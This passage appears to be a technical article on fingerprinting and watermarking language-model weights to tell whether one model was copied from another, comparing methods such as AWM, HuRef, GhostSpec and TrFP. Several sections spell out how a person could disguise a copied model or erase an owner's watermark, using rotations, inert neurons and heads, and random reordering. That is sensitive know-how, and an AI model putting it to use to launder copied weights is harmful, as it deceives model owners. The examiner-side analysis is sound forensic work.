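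Zhang, Zheng and colleagues use the same formula inside attention heads. Leaving out the biases, they decompose W_QᵀW_Q′ + W_KᵀW_K′, where the primes mark the second model, to get the single rotation that brings the two models' queries and keys closest together. This suits heads without RoPE. With RoPE, each pair of coordinates has its own angle, which the examiner can find by solving a two-dimensional problem like the one above.

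### How AWM compares two models

Zeng, Chen and colleagues search only for signed permutations of the stream. Their method, AWM, uses the tokens shared by both vocabularies to solve the linear assignment problem for the embedding columns. This gives a permutation matrix P and a diagonal matrix D of signs. Scaling the whole stream does not affect the result, because it leaves cosines unchanged.

AWM then converts the query and key matrices of model A to the coordinates of model B, which turns W_Q into DPᵀW_Q and W_K into DPᵀW_K. The two models may still differ by a rotation C inside each head. AWM does not estimate C, since the product W_Q W_Qᵀ is the same for every rotation:

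W_Q C (W_Q C)ᵀ = W_Q CCᵀ W_Qᵀ = W_Q W_Qᵀ.

Each entry of this d × d matrix is the inner product of two rows of W_Q. Let K be the matrix for the converted model A and L the one for model B, both with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of ones. The score is the unbiased centred kernel alignment, or UCKA:

UCKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)), where

H(K, L) = [tr(KL) + (1ᵀK1)(1ᵀL1) / ((d−1)(d−2)) − 2 · 1ᵀKL1 / (d−2)] / (d(d−3)).

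The trace of KL is the inner product of the two matrices, and the other terms remove the effect of their row and column averages. UCKA is therefore a cosine-like similarity, with values from −1 to 1. AWM takes its absolute value and averages it over the query and key matrices of all layers. If the models differ in depth, AWM scores every layer of one against every layer of the other and solves a second assignment problem to pair the layers. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

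Removing the diagonals matters because they raise the score of unrelated matrices. If two independent random d × d matrices have rows of length close to 1, the product of each matrix with its transpose has diagonal entries of about 1, so the inner product of the two products is about d. The squared length of each product is about 2d, half from the diagonal and half from the many small entries outside it. Ordinary kernel alignment, which keeps the diagonals, would therefore give the two matrices a score of about 0.5. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues switched to ordinary kernel alignment, the average distance of fine-tuned models from unrelated ones fell from 356 standard deviations to 18.

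UCKA changes if a suspect uses the scale factors that RoPE allows. Suppose all coordinate pairs contribute equally, and the suspect multiplies the queries of half the pairs by 3 and those of the other half by 1/3, with the reciprocal factors for the keys. The score of an exact copy should then fall to about 72 percent, and more extreme factors would lower it further. An examiner can prevent this by first rescaling every pair so its query and key columns have the same length. The examiner also has to multiply the norm gains into the matrices before the comparison.

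### Results on 150 pairs

Zeng, Chen and colleagues tested AWM on the same 60 derived and 90 unrelated pairs as HuRef. The derived models cover six kinds of change, with ten models for each: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, extension to images or sound, pruning, and conversion into a mixture of experts. The unrelated pairs come from ten independent models with about 7 billion parameters and ten with about 13 billion. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often a derived pair outscores an unrelated one.

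| Method | AUC | Derived pairs detected at 1 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 100 percent |
| HuRef | 0.957 | 86.7 percent |
| PCS | 0.860 | 43.3 percent |
| REEF | 0.778 | 30.0 percent |

AWM separated the two groups perfectly. Under AWM, the unrelated pairs scored 0.49 percent on average for the smaller models and 0.26 percent for the larger ones, compared with 3.56 and 2.17 percent under HuRef. The highest AWM score for an unrelated pair was 1.5 percent, for two generations of OpenLLaMA.

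The results for single derivatives are in standard deviations from the mean of the unrelated pairs. A perfect score of 100 percent lies about 355 standard deviations above that mean, so one standard deviation is roughly 0.28 percentage points. Llemma, whose ICS was only 22.6, is 250 standard deviations away, or at about 71 percent. One reason for the difference is that AWM's score rests on products of two weight matrices, whereas HuRef's terms multiply four. The hardest cases were these:

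| Derived model | How its makers produced it | AWM | HuRef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | pruned from Llama-3-8B, then trained on its outputs | 12.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | the same | 106.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.5 trillion further tokens | 135.2 | 0.6 |
| MiniCPM-MoE | conversion into a mixture of experts | 150.2 | 11.4 |

Llama-3.2-1B has a similarity of only about 4 percent to its base, compared with 1.5 percent for the closest unrelated pair. Similarity perfectly separates related from unrelated pairs in this test set, but a slightly more thorough reworking of a small pruned model could lower its similarity to the level of an unrelated pair. Finding no false alarms in 90 pairs also doesn't prove that they are very rare. Even if the pairs were independent, the true rate could be as high as 3 percent, and they are not independent, because each of the 20 models appears in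 nine of them.

AWM remained effective with only about 100 shared tokens, because that is enough to identify matching columns. Two unrelated columns of 100 random entries have a cosine of around 0.1, and the largest of 4,096 such values is usually below 0.4, while the correct match has a cosine near 1.

### Why column matching cannot undo a rotation

If a suspect rotates the stream with an orthogonal matrix Q, the embedding matrix E becomes EQ. Write e_k for column k of E and q_kl for the entries of Q. Column l of the new matrix is then

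Σ_k q_kl e_k,

a mixture of all the old columns. If the old columns are orthogonal and of equal length, its cosine with e_k is simply q_kl. For a random rotation of width 4,096, these entries are of the order of 1/64, or 0.016, and the largest one in a row is only about 0.06. The Hungarian algorithm still returns a pairing, but this pairing has nothing to do with the rotation. With the Hadamard matrices that quantisation tools use, all entries are exactly 1/64 or −1/64, so every possible pairing has the same total.

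AWM would then compare the query and key matrices in the wrong coordinates and give a perfect copy about the same score as an unrelated model. Zeng, Chen and colleagues disguised five models, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with permutations, sign flips, scaling and orthogonal transformations, and AWM scored every copy at 100 percent. But the orthogonal transformations in their analysis rotate the query and key coordinates, so this result doesn't show whether AWM can recognize a copy whose residual stream has been rotated.

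Procrustes alignment on the shared tokens can undo such a rotation. In an exact copy, Y = XQ and therefore XᵀY = XᵀXQ. Since XᵀX is symmetric, we can write it as VΛVᵀ with V orthogonal and Λ diagonal. The singular value decomposition of XᵀY is then V Λ (QᵀV)ᵀ, and the Procrustes formula returns

V (QᵀV)ᵀ = VVᵀQ = Q.

This requires XᵀX to be invertible, so the examiner needs at least d tokens with linearly independent embeddings. For a stream of width 4,096, that means at least 4,096 tokens instead of AWM's 100. The examiner then replaces diag(g)W_Q with Qᵀ diag(g)W_Q in model A, does the same for the keys, and computes UCKA as before. Permutations and sign flips are orthogonal, so this step covers them too.

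### Similarity that the alignment creates

A rotation of the residual stream has millions of free parameters, so Procrustes alignment can make unrelated models look alike. Similarly, Zeng, Chen and colleagues avoid estimating the rotations inside attention because an orthogonal matrix can have nearly as many parameters as the weights it is supposed to align.

To see how large the effect is, let X and Y be independent n × d random matrices with independent standard normal entries. Each has a length (Frobenius norm) of about √(nd), so the highest cosine similarity that alignment can achieve is about the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by nd.

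With only a few tokens, the rows of X are nearly orthogonal and have length about √d, and the same is true of Y. Some rotation then takes every row of X almost exactly to its counterpart in Y, so the cosine is close to 1.

With many more tokens than dimensions, each entry of XᵀY is a sum of n independent products, so XᵀY behaves like a random matrix with entries of size √n. The singular values of a random d × d matrix with entries of size 1 average 8/(3π) · √d, or about 0.849√d. Adding up d of them and multiplying by √n gives

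cosine ≈ 0.849 · d · √d · √n / (nd) = 0.849 · √(d/n).

For a width of 4,096 and 32,000 tokens, this is 0.30. The approximation is too high when n equals d, where the known distribution for products of two square random matrices gives 0.75. The table compares the best rotation with the best signed permutation. The values for the signed permutation follow from the largest cosines that occur by chance between columns.

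| Shared tokens | Best signed permutation | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.35 | 0.99 |
| 4,096 | about 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 32,000 | about 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 128,000 | about 0.01 | 0.15 |

An examiner should therefore expect a cosine of 0.3 after rotation from two models with nothing in common. Real embeddings probably score higher, because a model's embeddings usually share a common component and models that learn from similar text arrange words in similar ways. The hidden states of unrelated models can also score high under REEF, whose measure ignores rotations. In the test by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, REEF gave the unrelated pairs average scores of 42 and 47 percent. LLaMA-2-13B and OpenLLaMA-13B, which have separate origins, scored 96.2 percent.

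The remedy is to compute the score on data not used for the alignment. If the examiner fits Q on 16,000 of the 32,000 tokens, random embeddings have a cosine of just over 0.4 on those tokens, but on the order of 0.0001 on the other 16,000. An exact copy has a cosine of 1 on both halves.

Held-out layers are a stricter test than held-out tokens, because resemblance that comes from similar training text extends to tokens outside the fit. To pass the stricter test, a rotation fitted to the embeddings must also align the query and key matrices of every layer, and there is no reason to expect this if the two models were trained independently. AWM already takes the permutation from the embeddings and the score from the attention matrices, which helps explain why its scores for unrelated pairs are so low.

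### Recovering a secret rotation

*Privacy from Symmetry* describes an adversary with almost the same task as the examiner. A client fine-tunes a public model, rotates its residual stream with a secret matrix Q, rotates the query and key coordinates of each layer with a secret matrix C, and uploads the layers to a server. The client keeps the embeddings. The server, which is the adversary, knows the original public model and tries to find Q so that it can read the client's text.

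Without the embeddings, the server has to estimate Q and C together. For one layer, it looks for the orthogonal matrices that minimise

‖W_Q′ − QᵀW_Q C‖² + ‖W_K′ − QᵀW_K C‖²,

where the primes mark the uploaded matrices. No closed formula solves this two-sided problem. With Q fixed, however, finding C is an ordinary Procrustes problem, and the same is true of Q with C fixed, so the attack alternates between them for 1,000 rounds. It can use only one layer at a time, because every layer has its own C.

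Gram-matrix alignment avoids this limit by multiplying the query and key matrices first, as HuRef does. The product G = W_K W_Qᵀ no longer contains C, and in the uploaded model it becomes QᵀGQ. All layers now share the single unknown Q, and the attack minimises

Σ ‖G′ − QᵀGQ‖²

over all layers by 2,500 steps of gradient descent on the set of orthogonal matrices.

Both attacks became less accurate as the client fine-tuned the model further on medical abstracts, and the two-sided Procrustes attack failed sooner. Once the fine-tuned model had reached its lowest perplexity, the correct token was among the server's ten best guesses 0 percent of the time with Procrustes and at most 1.3 percent of the time with Gram-matrix alignment, across Llama-3.2-1B and three sizes of GPT-2.

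An examiner's task is usually easier than these figures suggest. The client used a large learning rate, 10⁻³, to move the weights away from the public ones. Even when the client did not rotate the model, the server found the right token among its ten best guesses only 17 to 39 percent of the time. An examiner also has the suspect's embeddings and needs only a similarity clearly above chance, not a rotation accurate enough to identify single tokens. The experiment does show that alignment can fail on a heavily retrained copy, so a low score after an iterative search may mean that the search failed, and is not proof of independence.

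The same study tested a much simpler attack that matches tokens by the lengths of their embeddings, which rotation does not change. This identified nearly every token when the client left the embeddings untouched, but none after fine-tuning. An examiner could use length matching to pair up the tokens of two models if the suspect has renumbered the vocabulary.

### Aligning independently trained models

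Research on model merging tests what alignment does to unrelated models. It aims to average the weights of two separately trained models without ruining them. The usual measure is the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above that of the two original models along the straight line between their weights. A barrier of zero means every weighted average of the two works about as well as the originals.

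Theus and colleagues first align the residual stream with a single Procrustes rotation, fitted to the matrices that read from it and write to it. They then pair the heads by comparing QK and VO products, and pair the neurons by linear assignment. These steps use only the weights. Finally, they adjust the alignment by gradient descent to lower the averaged model's loss on real data. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* extends this last step by transforming both models instead of one and by also adjusting the coordinates inside the heads. The table gives the loss barriers from both studies.

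| Pair of models | No alignment | Alignment by weights | Alignment trained on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 models | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

The two versions of each Pythia model differ in whether their training text contained duplicates. Aligning them by weights barely lowers the barrier between them and sometimes raises it. This helps innocent developers, because this kind of alignment does not make an independent model look like a copy. Aligning by weights helped more with the small GPT-2 models of Theus and colleagues, which have six layers and a width of 512.

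Training the alignment on the loss nearly removes the barrier between the Pythia models. For two versions of OLMo-7B, it lowers the barrier from 8.10 to 1.53. An examiner therefore cannot use a low barrier after such training as evidence that one model was derived from the other.

Part of the improvement comes from training the alignment on Wikipedia text. The two original Pythia-160M models have perplexities of 71.3 and 64.7 on Wikipedia, but a 90/10 mixture of them reaches 45.4. Undoing a symmetry transformation could not make the mixture better than both originals, so the alignment has also adapted to Wikipedia. On other tasks, the merged models remain well behind the originals. Pythia-410M correctly answers 81.5 percent of the questions in SciQ, a science test, while the evenly mixed model answers 60.0 percent after alignment and 31.5 percent without it.

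Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that a smaller distance between two models need not mean much either. Rotating the heads of one image classifier brought its weights closer to another's than permutations alone did. Yet when they simply averaged the two models, accuracy on a ten-class test rose only from 7.6 to 10.2 percent, about what guessing would achieve. How much closer two models move during alignment mostly reflects how flexible the alignment was.

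### Matching neurons by their activations

An examiner still needs to know how high a score chance alone can produce. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses p-values, which give the probability of a score at least as high if the two models come from independent random initialisations. The method makes altered copies of one model, each as likely as the original if the models are independent, and measures how similar each copy is to the other model. Reordering neurons is one way to make such copies, since a random initialisation has no preferred order. If the original is more similar to the other model than each of 99 copies is, the p-value is 0.01. The paper applied such tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open models and identified every pair that was not independent.

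A suspect can defeat an order-sensitive version of the test by shuffling the neurons, because the model they publish is then no more similar to the original than any of the examiner's reordered copies. To handle this, the paper proposes a test that matches hidden activations between the two models. The examiner runs both models on the same inputs and pairs neurons that respond alike. Rotating the residual stream does not interfere with this matching, because it leaves the neurons' inputs unchanged.

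In a gated layer, the examiner can check such a pairing by making it twice, once from the gate activations and once from the up-projection activations. Since a suspect must move a neuron's gate and up columns together, both pairings of a true copy recover the same order. Two unrelated orderings of 11,008 neurons agree on only one neuron on average. Searching for the best fit in each pairing does not inflate this agreement, because a chance fit to the g
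 activations does not help predict the best fit to the up-projection activations. Independent models could still agree on more than one neuron if training on similar text had given them some of the same neurons.

The activation test also works across different architectures and can locate the parts that two models share. This is useful when somebody has built a new model around a few copied layers, because the average similarity over all layers might be too low to raise suspicion.

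## Disguises that need no retraining

A suspect who wants to hide a copy by linear algebra alone can rewrite the weights without changing the outputs, either within the same architecture or in a larger one, or can change the weights slightly and accept slightly different outputs. An examiner can undo or cancel nearly all of these changes, but only after correcting the published methods.

### Exact rewritings within one architecture

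The table shows whether an exact copy keeps its perfect score after each rewriting. "Proved" and "measured" refer to published proofs and tests, and "derived" means the answer follows from the method's formulas. The first five methods are as their makers describe them. In the last column, the examiner folds the norm gains, rotates one model's stream onto the other's by Procrustes alignment of the embeddings, and computes AWM's score.

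| Rewriting | PCS | HuRef | GhostSpec | SELF | AWM | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of neurons | no, measured | yes, proved | yes, measured | yes, derived | yes, derived | yes, derived |
| Order of heads | no, derived | yes, derived | yes, derived | yes, proved | yes, derived | yes, derived |
| Factors moved between up- and down-projections | no, derived | yes, derived | yes, derived | yes, derived | yes, derived | yes, derived |
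| Coordinates inside heads | no, measured | yes, proved | yes, proved | yes, proved | rotations only, derived | rotations only, derived |
| Factors moved between norm gains and weights | no, derived | no, derived | no, derived | no, derived | no, derived | yes, derived |
| Order of stream coordinates | no, measured | yes, proved | yes, derived | yes, proved | yes, proved | yes, derived |
| Full rotation of the stream | no, derived | no, derived | no, derived | nearly, measured | no, derived | yes, derived |

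GhostSpec, *SELF* and AWM pass the tests on neurons because they use no feed-forward weights. The "nearly" for *SELF* comes from its experiment with a rotated and partly pruned Llama-2-7B, which stayed within the threshold for related models.

Folding the gains changes most of the failures into passes, because every QK, VO or up-times-down product M then becomes QᵀMQ in a rotated copy. As shown earlier, HuRef's terms and the two kinds of spectra do not change under such a rotation. Neither does the trace of M₁M₂ᵀ for the products of two layers, because

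tr(QᵀM₁Q · QᵀM₂ᵀQ) = tr(M₁M₂ᵀ).

A model with 32 layers has 64 QK and VO products, which give 2,080 such traces. Computing them doesn't require a list of tokens or a singular value decomposition.

AWM also needs the two other corrections described earlier, Procrustes alignment and the rescaling of RoPE coordinate pairs. After these corrections, only PCS still fails on the rewritings in the table.

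How to fold gains into weights depends on how the model stores them. In *Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (2025), Luan, Wei and colleagues found that moving factors between gains and weights did not preserve the function of Gemma-7B, and attributed this to a non-linear scaling in its norm. Gemma's norm multiplies each coordinate by one plus the stored number, so scaling the stored number does not scale the gain. A suspect can still scale the true gain and subtract one before storing it. An examiner therefore has to add one to Gemma's stored numbers before folding.

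### Extra neurons

A suspect can also enlarge a model without changing its function. The simplest way is to add a feed-forward neuron whose down row is zero. It contributes nothing to the output, whatever its gate and up columns contain, and it leaves the product W₁W₂ unchanged. The suspect can also split a neuron with down row w into two neurons that have the same gate and up columns as the original, and down rows αw and (1 − α)w. This also preserves both the output and W₁W₂.

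A neuron with a zero gate column does more damage to HuRef's feed-forward term. SiLU maps zero to zero, so the neuron never contributes to the output, but its up column times its down row is still added to W₁W₂. In the earlier SwiGLU example, W₁W₂ had the rows (−1, 3) and (5, −1). Adding a neuron with gate column (0, 0), up column (1, 0) and down row (10, 0) changes the first row to (9, 3).

Before comparing two layers, the examiner can reduce each one by deleting every neuron whose gate column, up column or down row is zero, and grouping neurons that share a gate column. The examiner then adds up the matrices u_j w_j within each group and deletes the group if the sum is zero.

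This reduction still misses some combinations. For both SiLU and GELU,

σ(z) − σ(−z) = z.

If two neurons have gate columns g and −g, the same up column u, and down rows w and −w, their combined output is (xg)(xu)w. Swapping g and u leaves this output unchanged, so a second pair with gate columns u and −u, up column g, and down rows −w and w cancels the first pair exactly. No two of these four neurons share a gate column. The four add nothing to W₁W₂, but they change the gate term W_G W_Gᵀ, so the examiner should also look for neurons with opposite gate columns.

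Theorems about a fixed architecture do not cover such additions. The symmetries in those theorems act on matrices of fixed sizes, and multiplying by an invertible matrix cannot turn a d × m matrix into a d × (m + 1) matrix. The theorems also exclude the weights that these additions produce. For example, a head with a zero output matrix violates the rank assumption in the RoPE theorem of Tran and colleagues, and a duplicated head violates the assumption that all heads have different query-key products.

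### Extra heads

Adding heads affects more methods than adding neurons, because HuRef, GhostSpec, *SELF* and AWM all use the query and key matrices. If a suspect adds a head with a zero output matrix, the head's arbitrary query and key weights enter the QK product whenever the examiner multiplies the layer's full query and key matrices.

For standard attention, the remedy follows from the earlier result that heads with different QK products cannot cancel each other. The examiner can compute each head's QK and VO products, add up the VO products of heads that share a QK product, and delete any group whose total is zero. Two layers that compute the same function must then have the same collection of QK and VO products, even if one layer had 32 heads and the other had 40. In a RoPE model, the examiner should merge two heads only if their query-key products agree at every distance.

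In a model with grouped-query attention, a suspect can store a separate copy of the shared key and value heads for every query head. Llama-3.1-8B would then have 32 key heads instead of 8, and the suspect could change the coordinates of each copy independently. The product for each query head stays the same, so the invariants still match if the examiner expands the original in the same way.

The copies can also be detected by their combined rank. Changing the coordinates of a key head does not change the space that its columns span, so four copies of one key head of width 128, placed side by side, have rank 128, whereas four independently trained heads would normally have rank 512. After light further training, the copies' other 384 singular values would no longer be zero but should still be small.

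### Extra layers and wider streams

A block leaves the residual stream unchanged if its output matrix W_O and down-projection W₂ are both zero, whatever its other weights are. HuRef uses only the last two layers, so appending two such blocks to the model would replace everything it compares. SELF uses the first eight layers, so inserting blocks at the start would push some of the original layers out of that range.

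GhostSpec handles such blocks better because it can skip layers. Its penalty for skipping affects only which matching it selects, because the final distance averages over the matched layers. For the other methods, the examiner can reduce the heads and neurons as described above and then delete every block that adds nothing to the stream.

Widening the residual stream gives a suspect less freedom than adding unused neurons. The extra coordinates cannot contain arbitrary numbers, because the norm includes them in the root mean square. The exact widening described earlier multiplies all nonzero singular values of a folded product by the same factor. GhostSpec and *SELF* both remove this factor when they normalise their lists. Procrustes alignment also works with streams of different widths, because the singular value decomposition of XᵀY then gives a rectangular Q.

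A suspect can turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts by copying each feed-forward layer several times. Because the experts are identical, the model's output stays the same as long as the router's coefficients add up to one. The examiner can detect this by comparing the experts with one another.

### Tests on expanded models

Most published tests of enlarged models use models that were also trained or merged, so they are harder than tests on exact rewritings. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Camelidae-8x7B, a mixture of experts built from it. GhostSpec gave the pair 0.976, its highest possible score, while PCS gave it 0.02. Mistral-7B and its enlarged derivative Chunky-Lemon-Cookie-11B also scored 0.976. The unrelated models Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B scored below 0.06 against Mistral-7B.

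These results depend partly on which weights GhostSpec uses. Converting a model into a mixture of experts replaces its feed-forward layers and can leave its attention layers almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues prefer attention weights to feed-forward weights for this reason.

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) study what they call weight repackaging, in which a developer enlarges an existing model and trains it further. One of their examples is SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 to 48 layers. Mistral-11B is a similar expansion.

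Their method runs both models on ten texts and uses independent component analysis to find 64 groups in each model of stream coordinates that rise and fall together. It then correlates the activity of every group in one model with that of every group in the other. The score is the highest average correlation among the 4,096 pairs. The table compares this score with centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure of hidden-state similarity that REEF uses. The Qwen models are the instruction-tuned versions.

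| Pair | FNF score | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method identifies the common origin of the Mistral derivatives and that CKA does not. However, CKA gives Mistral-7B and Mistral-11B a score of 0.99, so it misses only the two pairs with SOLAR. FNF gives SOLAR and Mistral-7B practically the same score as Qwen1.5-7B and the later-generation Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-3B scores almost as high against the wider Qwen2.5-7B. An FNF score of 0.57 therefore cannot distinguish copied weights from similar training by the same developer.

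FNF also depends on the coordinates of the stream. Copies with permuted weights scored at least 0.997 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. But a full rotation would mix each coordinate with all the others, so the groups of coordinates that the method looks for would no longer exist in the same form.

### Noise and trimming

A suspect who accepts small changes in the output can add noise to the weights. If the noise is independent of the weights and r times as large, the cosine between the original and the noisy weights is 1/√(1 + r²). For noise a tenth the size of the weights, the cosine is 0.995. To lower PCS below the threshold of 0.12 found by Wang and colleagues, the noise would have to be more than eight times as large as the weights, which would destroy the model.

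Spectra of products are also stable. If Δ and Γ are the changes to the query and key matrices,

(W_Q + Δ)(W_K + Γ)ᵀ − W_Q W_Kᵀ = ΔW_Kᵀ + W_QΓᵀ + ΔΓᵀ.

Write ‖W‖ for the largest singular value of W, and suppose that ‖Δ‖ and ‖Γ‖ are at most a fraction ε of ‖W_Q‖ and ‖W_K‖. By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of the QK product then moves by more than

(2ε + ε²) ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖.

With ε = 0.01, this limit is about 2 percent of ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖. It is the same for all singular values, so small ones can change by a large proportion. This is a reason to compare only the large ones, as GhostSpec and *SELF* do.

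Trimming weak directions means setting the smallest singular values of a matrix to zero. Trimming all singular values of W_Q up to τ changes each singular value of the QK product by at most τ‖W_K‖. Trimming the product itself leaves its larger singular values unchanged. GhostSpec's effective rank never exceeds the number of nonzero singular values, so its comparison never includes the zeros that trimming creates.

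Wang and colleagues cite a finding by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow that trimming small singular values harms a model much more after fine-tuning than before it. Versions of Llama-2-7B retrained after losing 50 and 70 percent of their individual weights still scored 0.973 and 0.965, respectively, under GhostSpec.

Adding noise to a permuted copy does not hide the permutation either. Luan and colleagues prove that linear assignment recovers the exact column order if the distance between the two closest columns of the original matrix is more than twice the length of the longest noise column. If the original columns are roughly orthogonal and equal in length, this guarantee holds until the longest noise column is about 0.7 times as long as an original column.

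In tests on six models, they recovered every permutation after rounding the weights to two bits and after setting 70 percent of them to zero. After fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, they recovered all but one permutation, even though the fine-tuning had severely damaged the models.

Rounding alone should barely affect HuRef. Tang and colleagues measured the ICS between each of three models and its version quantised with GPTQ, a common rounding method, and got 0.999 for Falcon3-7B, 0.980 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.007 for OLMo-2-7B. Rounding errors small enough to leave a model working cannot plausibly explain the last score, which more likely comes from how the test program unpacked or paired that model's weights.

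### The cost of 16-bit numbers

Mathematically exact rewritings can still change a model's outputs in practice, because model files usually store weights as 16-bit numbers. Fernandez and colleagues rewrote LLaMA-7B and counted how often its most likely next token changed on 1,000 texts of 256 tokens.

| Rewriting of LLaMA-7B | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Rotations of query and key coordinates | 0.18 percent |
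| Order of heads and neurons | 0.20 percent |
| Factors from 0.1 to 10 moved between gains and weights | 0.24 percent |
| All three | 1.77 percent |

They attribute the differences to rounding of the stored weights. That cannot explain the differences caused by permutations, which move the stored weights without changing their values. A permutation does change the order in which the machine adds products, and the machine rounds each intermediate result.

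When Luan and colleagues permuted heads, neurons and stream coordinates in six models, 0.13 percent of predictions changed for Llama-2-7B, between 1.1 and 1.5 percent for four others, and 7.7 percent for Gemma-7B. Perplexity rose by at most 0.001 in every model, so the changed predictions must mostly be cases in which two tokens were almost equally likely. An examiner who wants to confirm that two models compute the same function should therefore compare their logits at higher precision instead of counting changed tokens.

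Rounding also limits which matrices a suspect can use inside heads. Suppose the suspect stores W_V N and N⁻¹W_O, each with a relative rounding error of at most u. The error in their product, relative to the sizes of W_V and W_O, can be as large as about

2uκ,

where κ is the condition number of N, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For a rotation, κ = 1. The format bfloat16 has u = 1/256, so the limit is 0.8 percent for a rotation but 100 percent for a matrix with κ = 128.

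For example, let N have the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), which gives a condition number of about 400. Multiplying the value row (0.3, 0.5) by N gives (0.8, 0.805), which bfloat16 rounds to (0.80078, 0.80469). Multiplying the rounded row by N⁻¹, whose rows are (101, −100) and (−100, 100), gives (0.410, 0.391) instead of the original (0.3, 0.5).

An ill-conditioned N does not help the suspect, since the model's output and the examiner's VO product both depend on W_V N · N⁻¹W_O. Rounding errors large enough to spoil the comparison would also damage the model. The queries and keys of a RoPE model avoid this rounding problem because RoPE allows only a scaled rotation of each coordinate pair. Each rotation has a condition number of 1, and rounding errors grow and shrink with the scale of the pair.

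### Training against a known fingerprint

To see what a suspect could gain by adding some training, Tang and colleagues attacked their own method, TrFP. It runs two models on the same 200 texts and records how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. For every text and layer, it computes three numbers:

- the length of the layer's update divided by the length of the stream before it
- the difference between this ratio and the previous layer's ratio
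- the distance between the stream after the layer and its starting point

TrFP subtracts each number's average over the texts, divides by its typical spread, and takes the cosine between the two models' results. In a test with 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, a threshold of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. Related pairs averaged 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248.

Tang and colleagues prove that permutations do not change these numbers. Their proof uses only the fact that a permutation preserves length, so it also applies to rotations. Rewritings inside a layer, including factors moved out of the gains, leave the stream unchanged. However, TrFP matches the layers of two models by relative depth, so extra blocks that do nothing can misalign them. The examiner should first delete blocks with zero updates.

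The attack assumes that the suspect knows everything about TrFP except the owner's texts. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 1,000 steps with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the weights. They added the TrFP score to the loss so that training would lower the score, and tried several coefficients for this term. During training, they computed the score on 200 questions from TruthfulQA as a substitute for the owner's texts, which were 200 texts from ToxiGen, a collection about toxic language.

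The score fell towards −1 on the substitute texts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's texts throughout. Giving the extra term more weight lowered the score on the owner's texts only a little further and increasingly damaged the models. For Falcon3-7B, doubling the weight from 5 to 10 removed much of the remaining performance and barely lowered that score.

TrFP's resistance therefore depends on keeping the texts secret, since a suspect who knew them could easily defeat it. The experiment tried only one substitute collection, and training against many kinds of text might transfer better to the owner's texts. An examiner who compares folded weight products needs no secret texts.

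### Secret marks made from symmetries

An owner can use the same rewritings to mark copies. In the scheme by Fernandez and colleagues, the owner lists 256 permutations for the neurons of each layer and another 256 for its heads. Choosing one item from a list records one byte, so a model with 32 layers can carry a 64-byte identifier. Also rotating the queries and keys, and moving factors out of the gains, raises this to 160 bytes. To read the mark, the owner applies all 256 options to the original matrix and finds which result is closest to the matrix in the leaked copy.

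A partly erased mark can still identify a recipient. If 8 of the 64 bytes match a recipient's identifier, the probability of a coincidence is about 10⁻⁸. After the weights were rounded to three bits, reading 100 rows of each matrix recovered 72 percent of the permutation bytes, and reading the full matrices recovered all of them.

Anyone who knows this scheme can overwrite the mark, although the model remains recognisable as a copy. A random reordering removes the mark completely. If the recipient picks each possible reordering with equal probability, every resulting order is equally likely, whatever order the owner chose. The result therefore contains no information about the owner's choice, and no method can recover the mark from it.

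Luan and colleagues try to make overwriting harder with an error-correcting code, which spreads an identifier over many permutations so that the owner can reconstruct it from a few. Llama-3.2-1B has room for 33 permutations. With their settings, one intact permutation is enough if the owner can tell that the other 32 are corrupt. In two million simulated attacks that replaced 32 permutations, the owner always recovered the identifier. When attackers replaced all 33, the identifier was lost, but none of two million attempts produced another valid one. The code makes it hard to blame another recipient, but it cannot stop somebody from erasing the identifier by reordering every layer.

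Their method of reading the mark also has a weakness. They read the order of the heads from the value matrices because changes to the query and key coordinates do not affect them, but a suspect can change the value coordinates too. The owner can avoid this by matching the heads' VO products instead.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, instead change the model's function slightly. The owner selects 50 places in the embedding matrix and alters a few numbers at each. The altered rows, rearranged by a secret permutation, give zero when multiplied by a matrix computed from the query and key weights. To detect the watermark, the owner checks whether the secret permutations give results closer to zero than random ones do.

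A symmetry cannot erase this mark, because the mark is not encoded as a choice among equivalent weights. It survives any exact rewriting that the owner can undo or cancel. Adding the mark changes the model slightly, but Llama-3-8B's average over ten benchmarks stayed within about half a point of the original 65.6.

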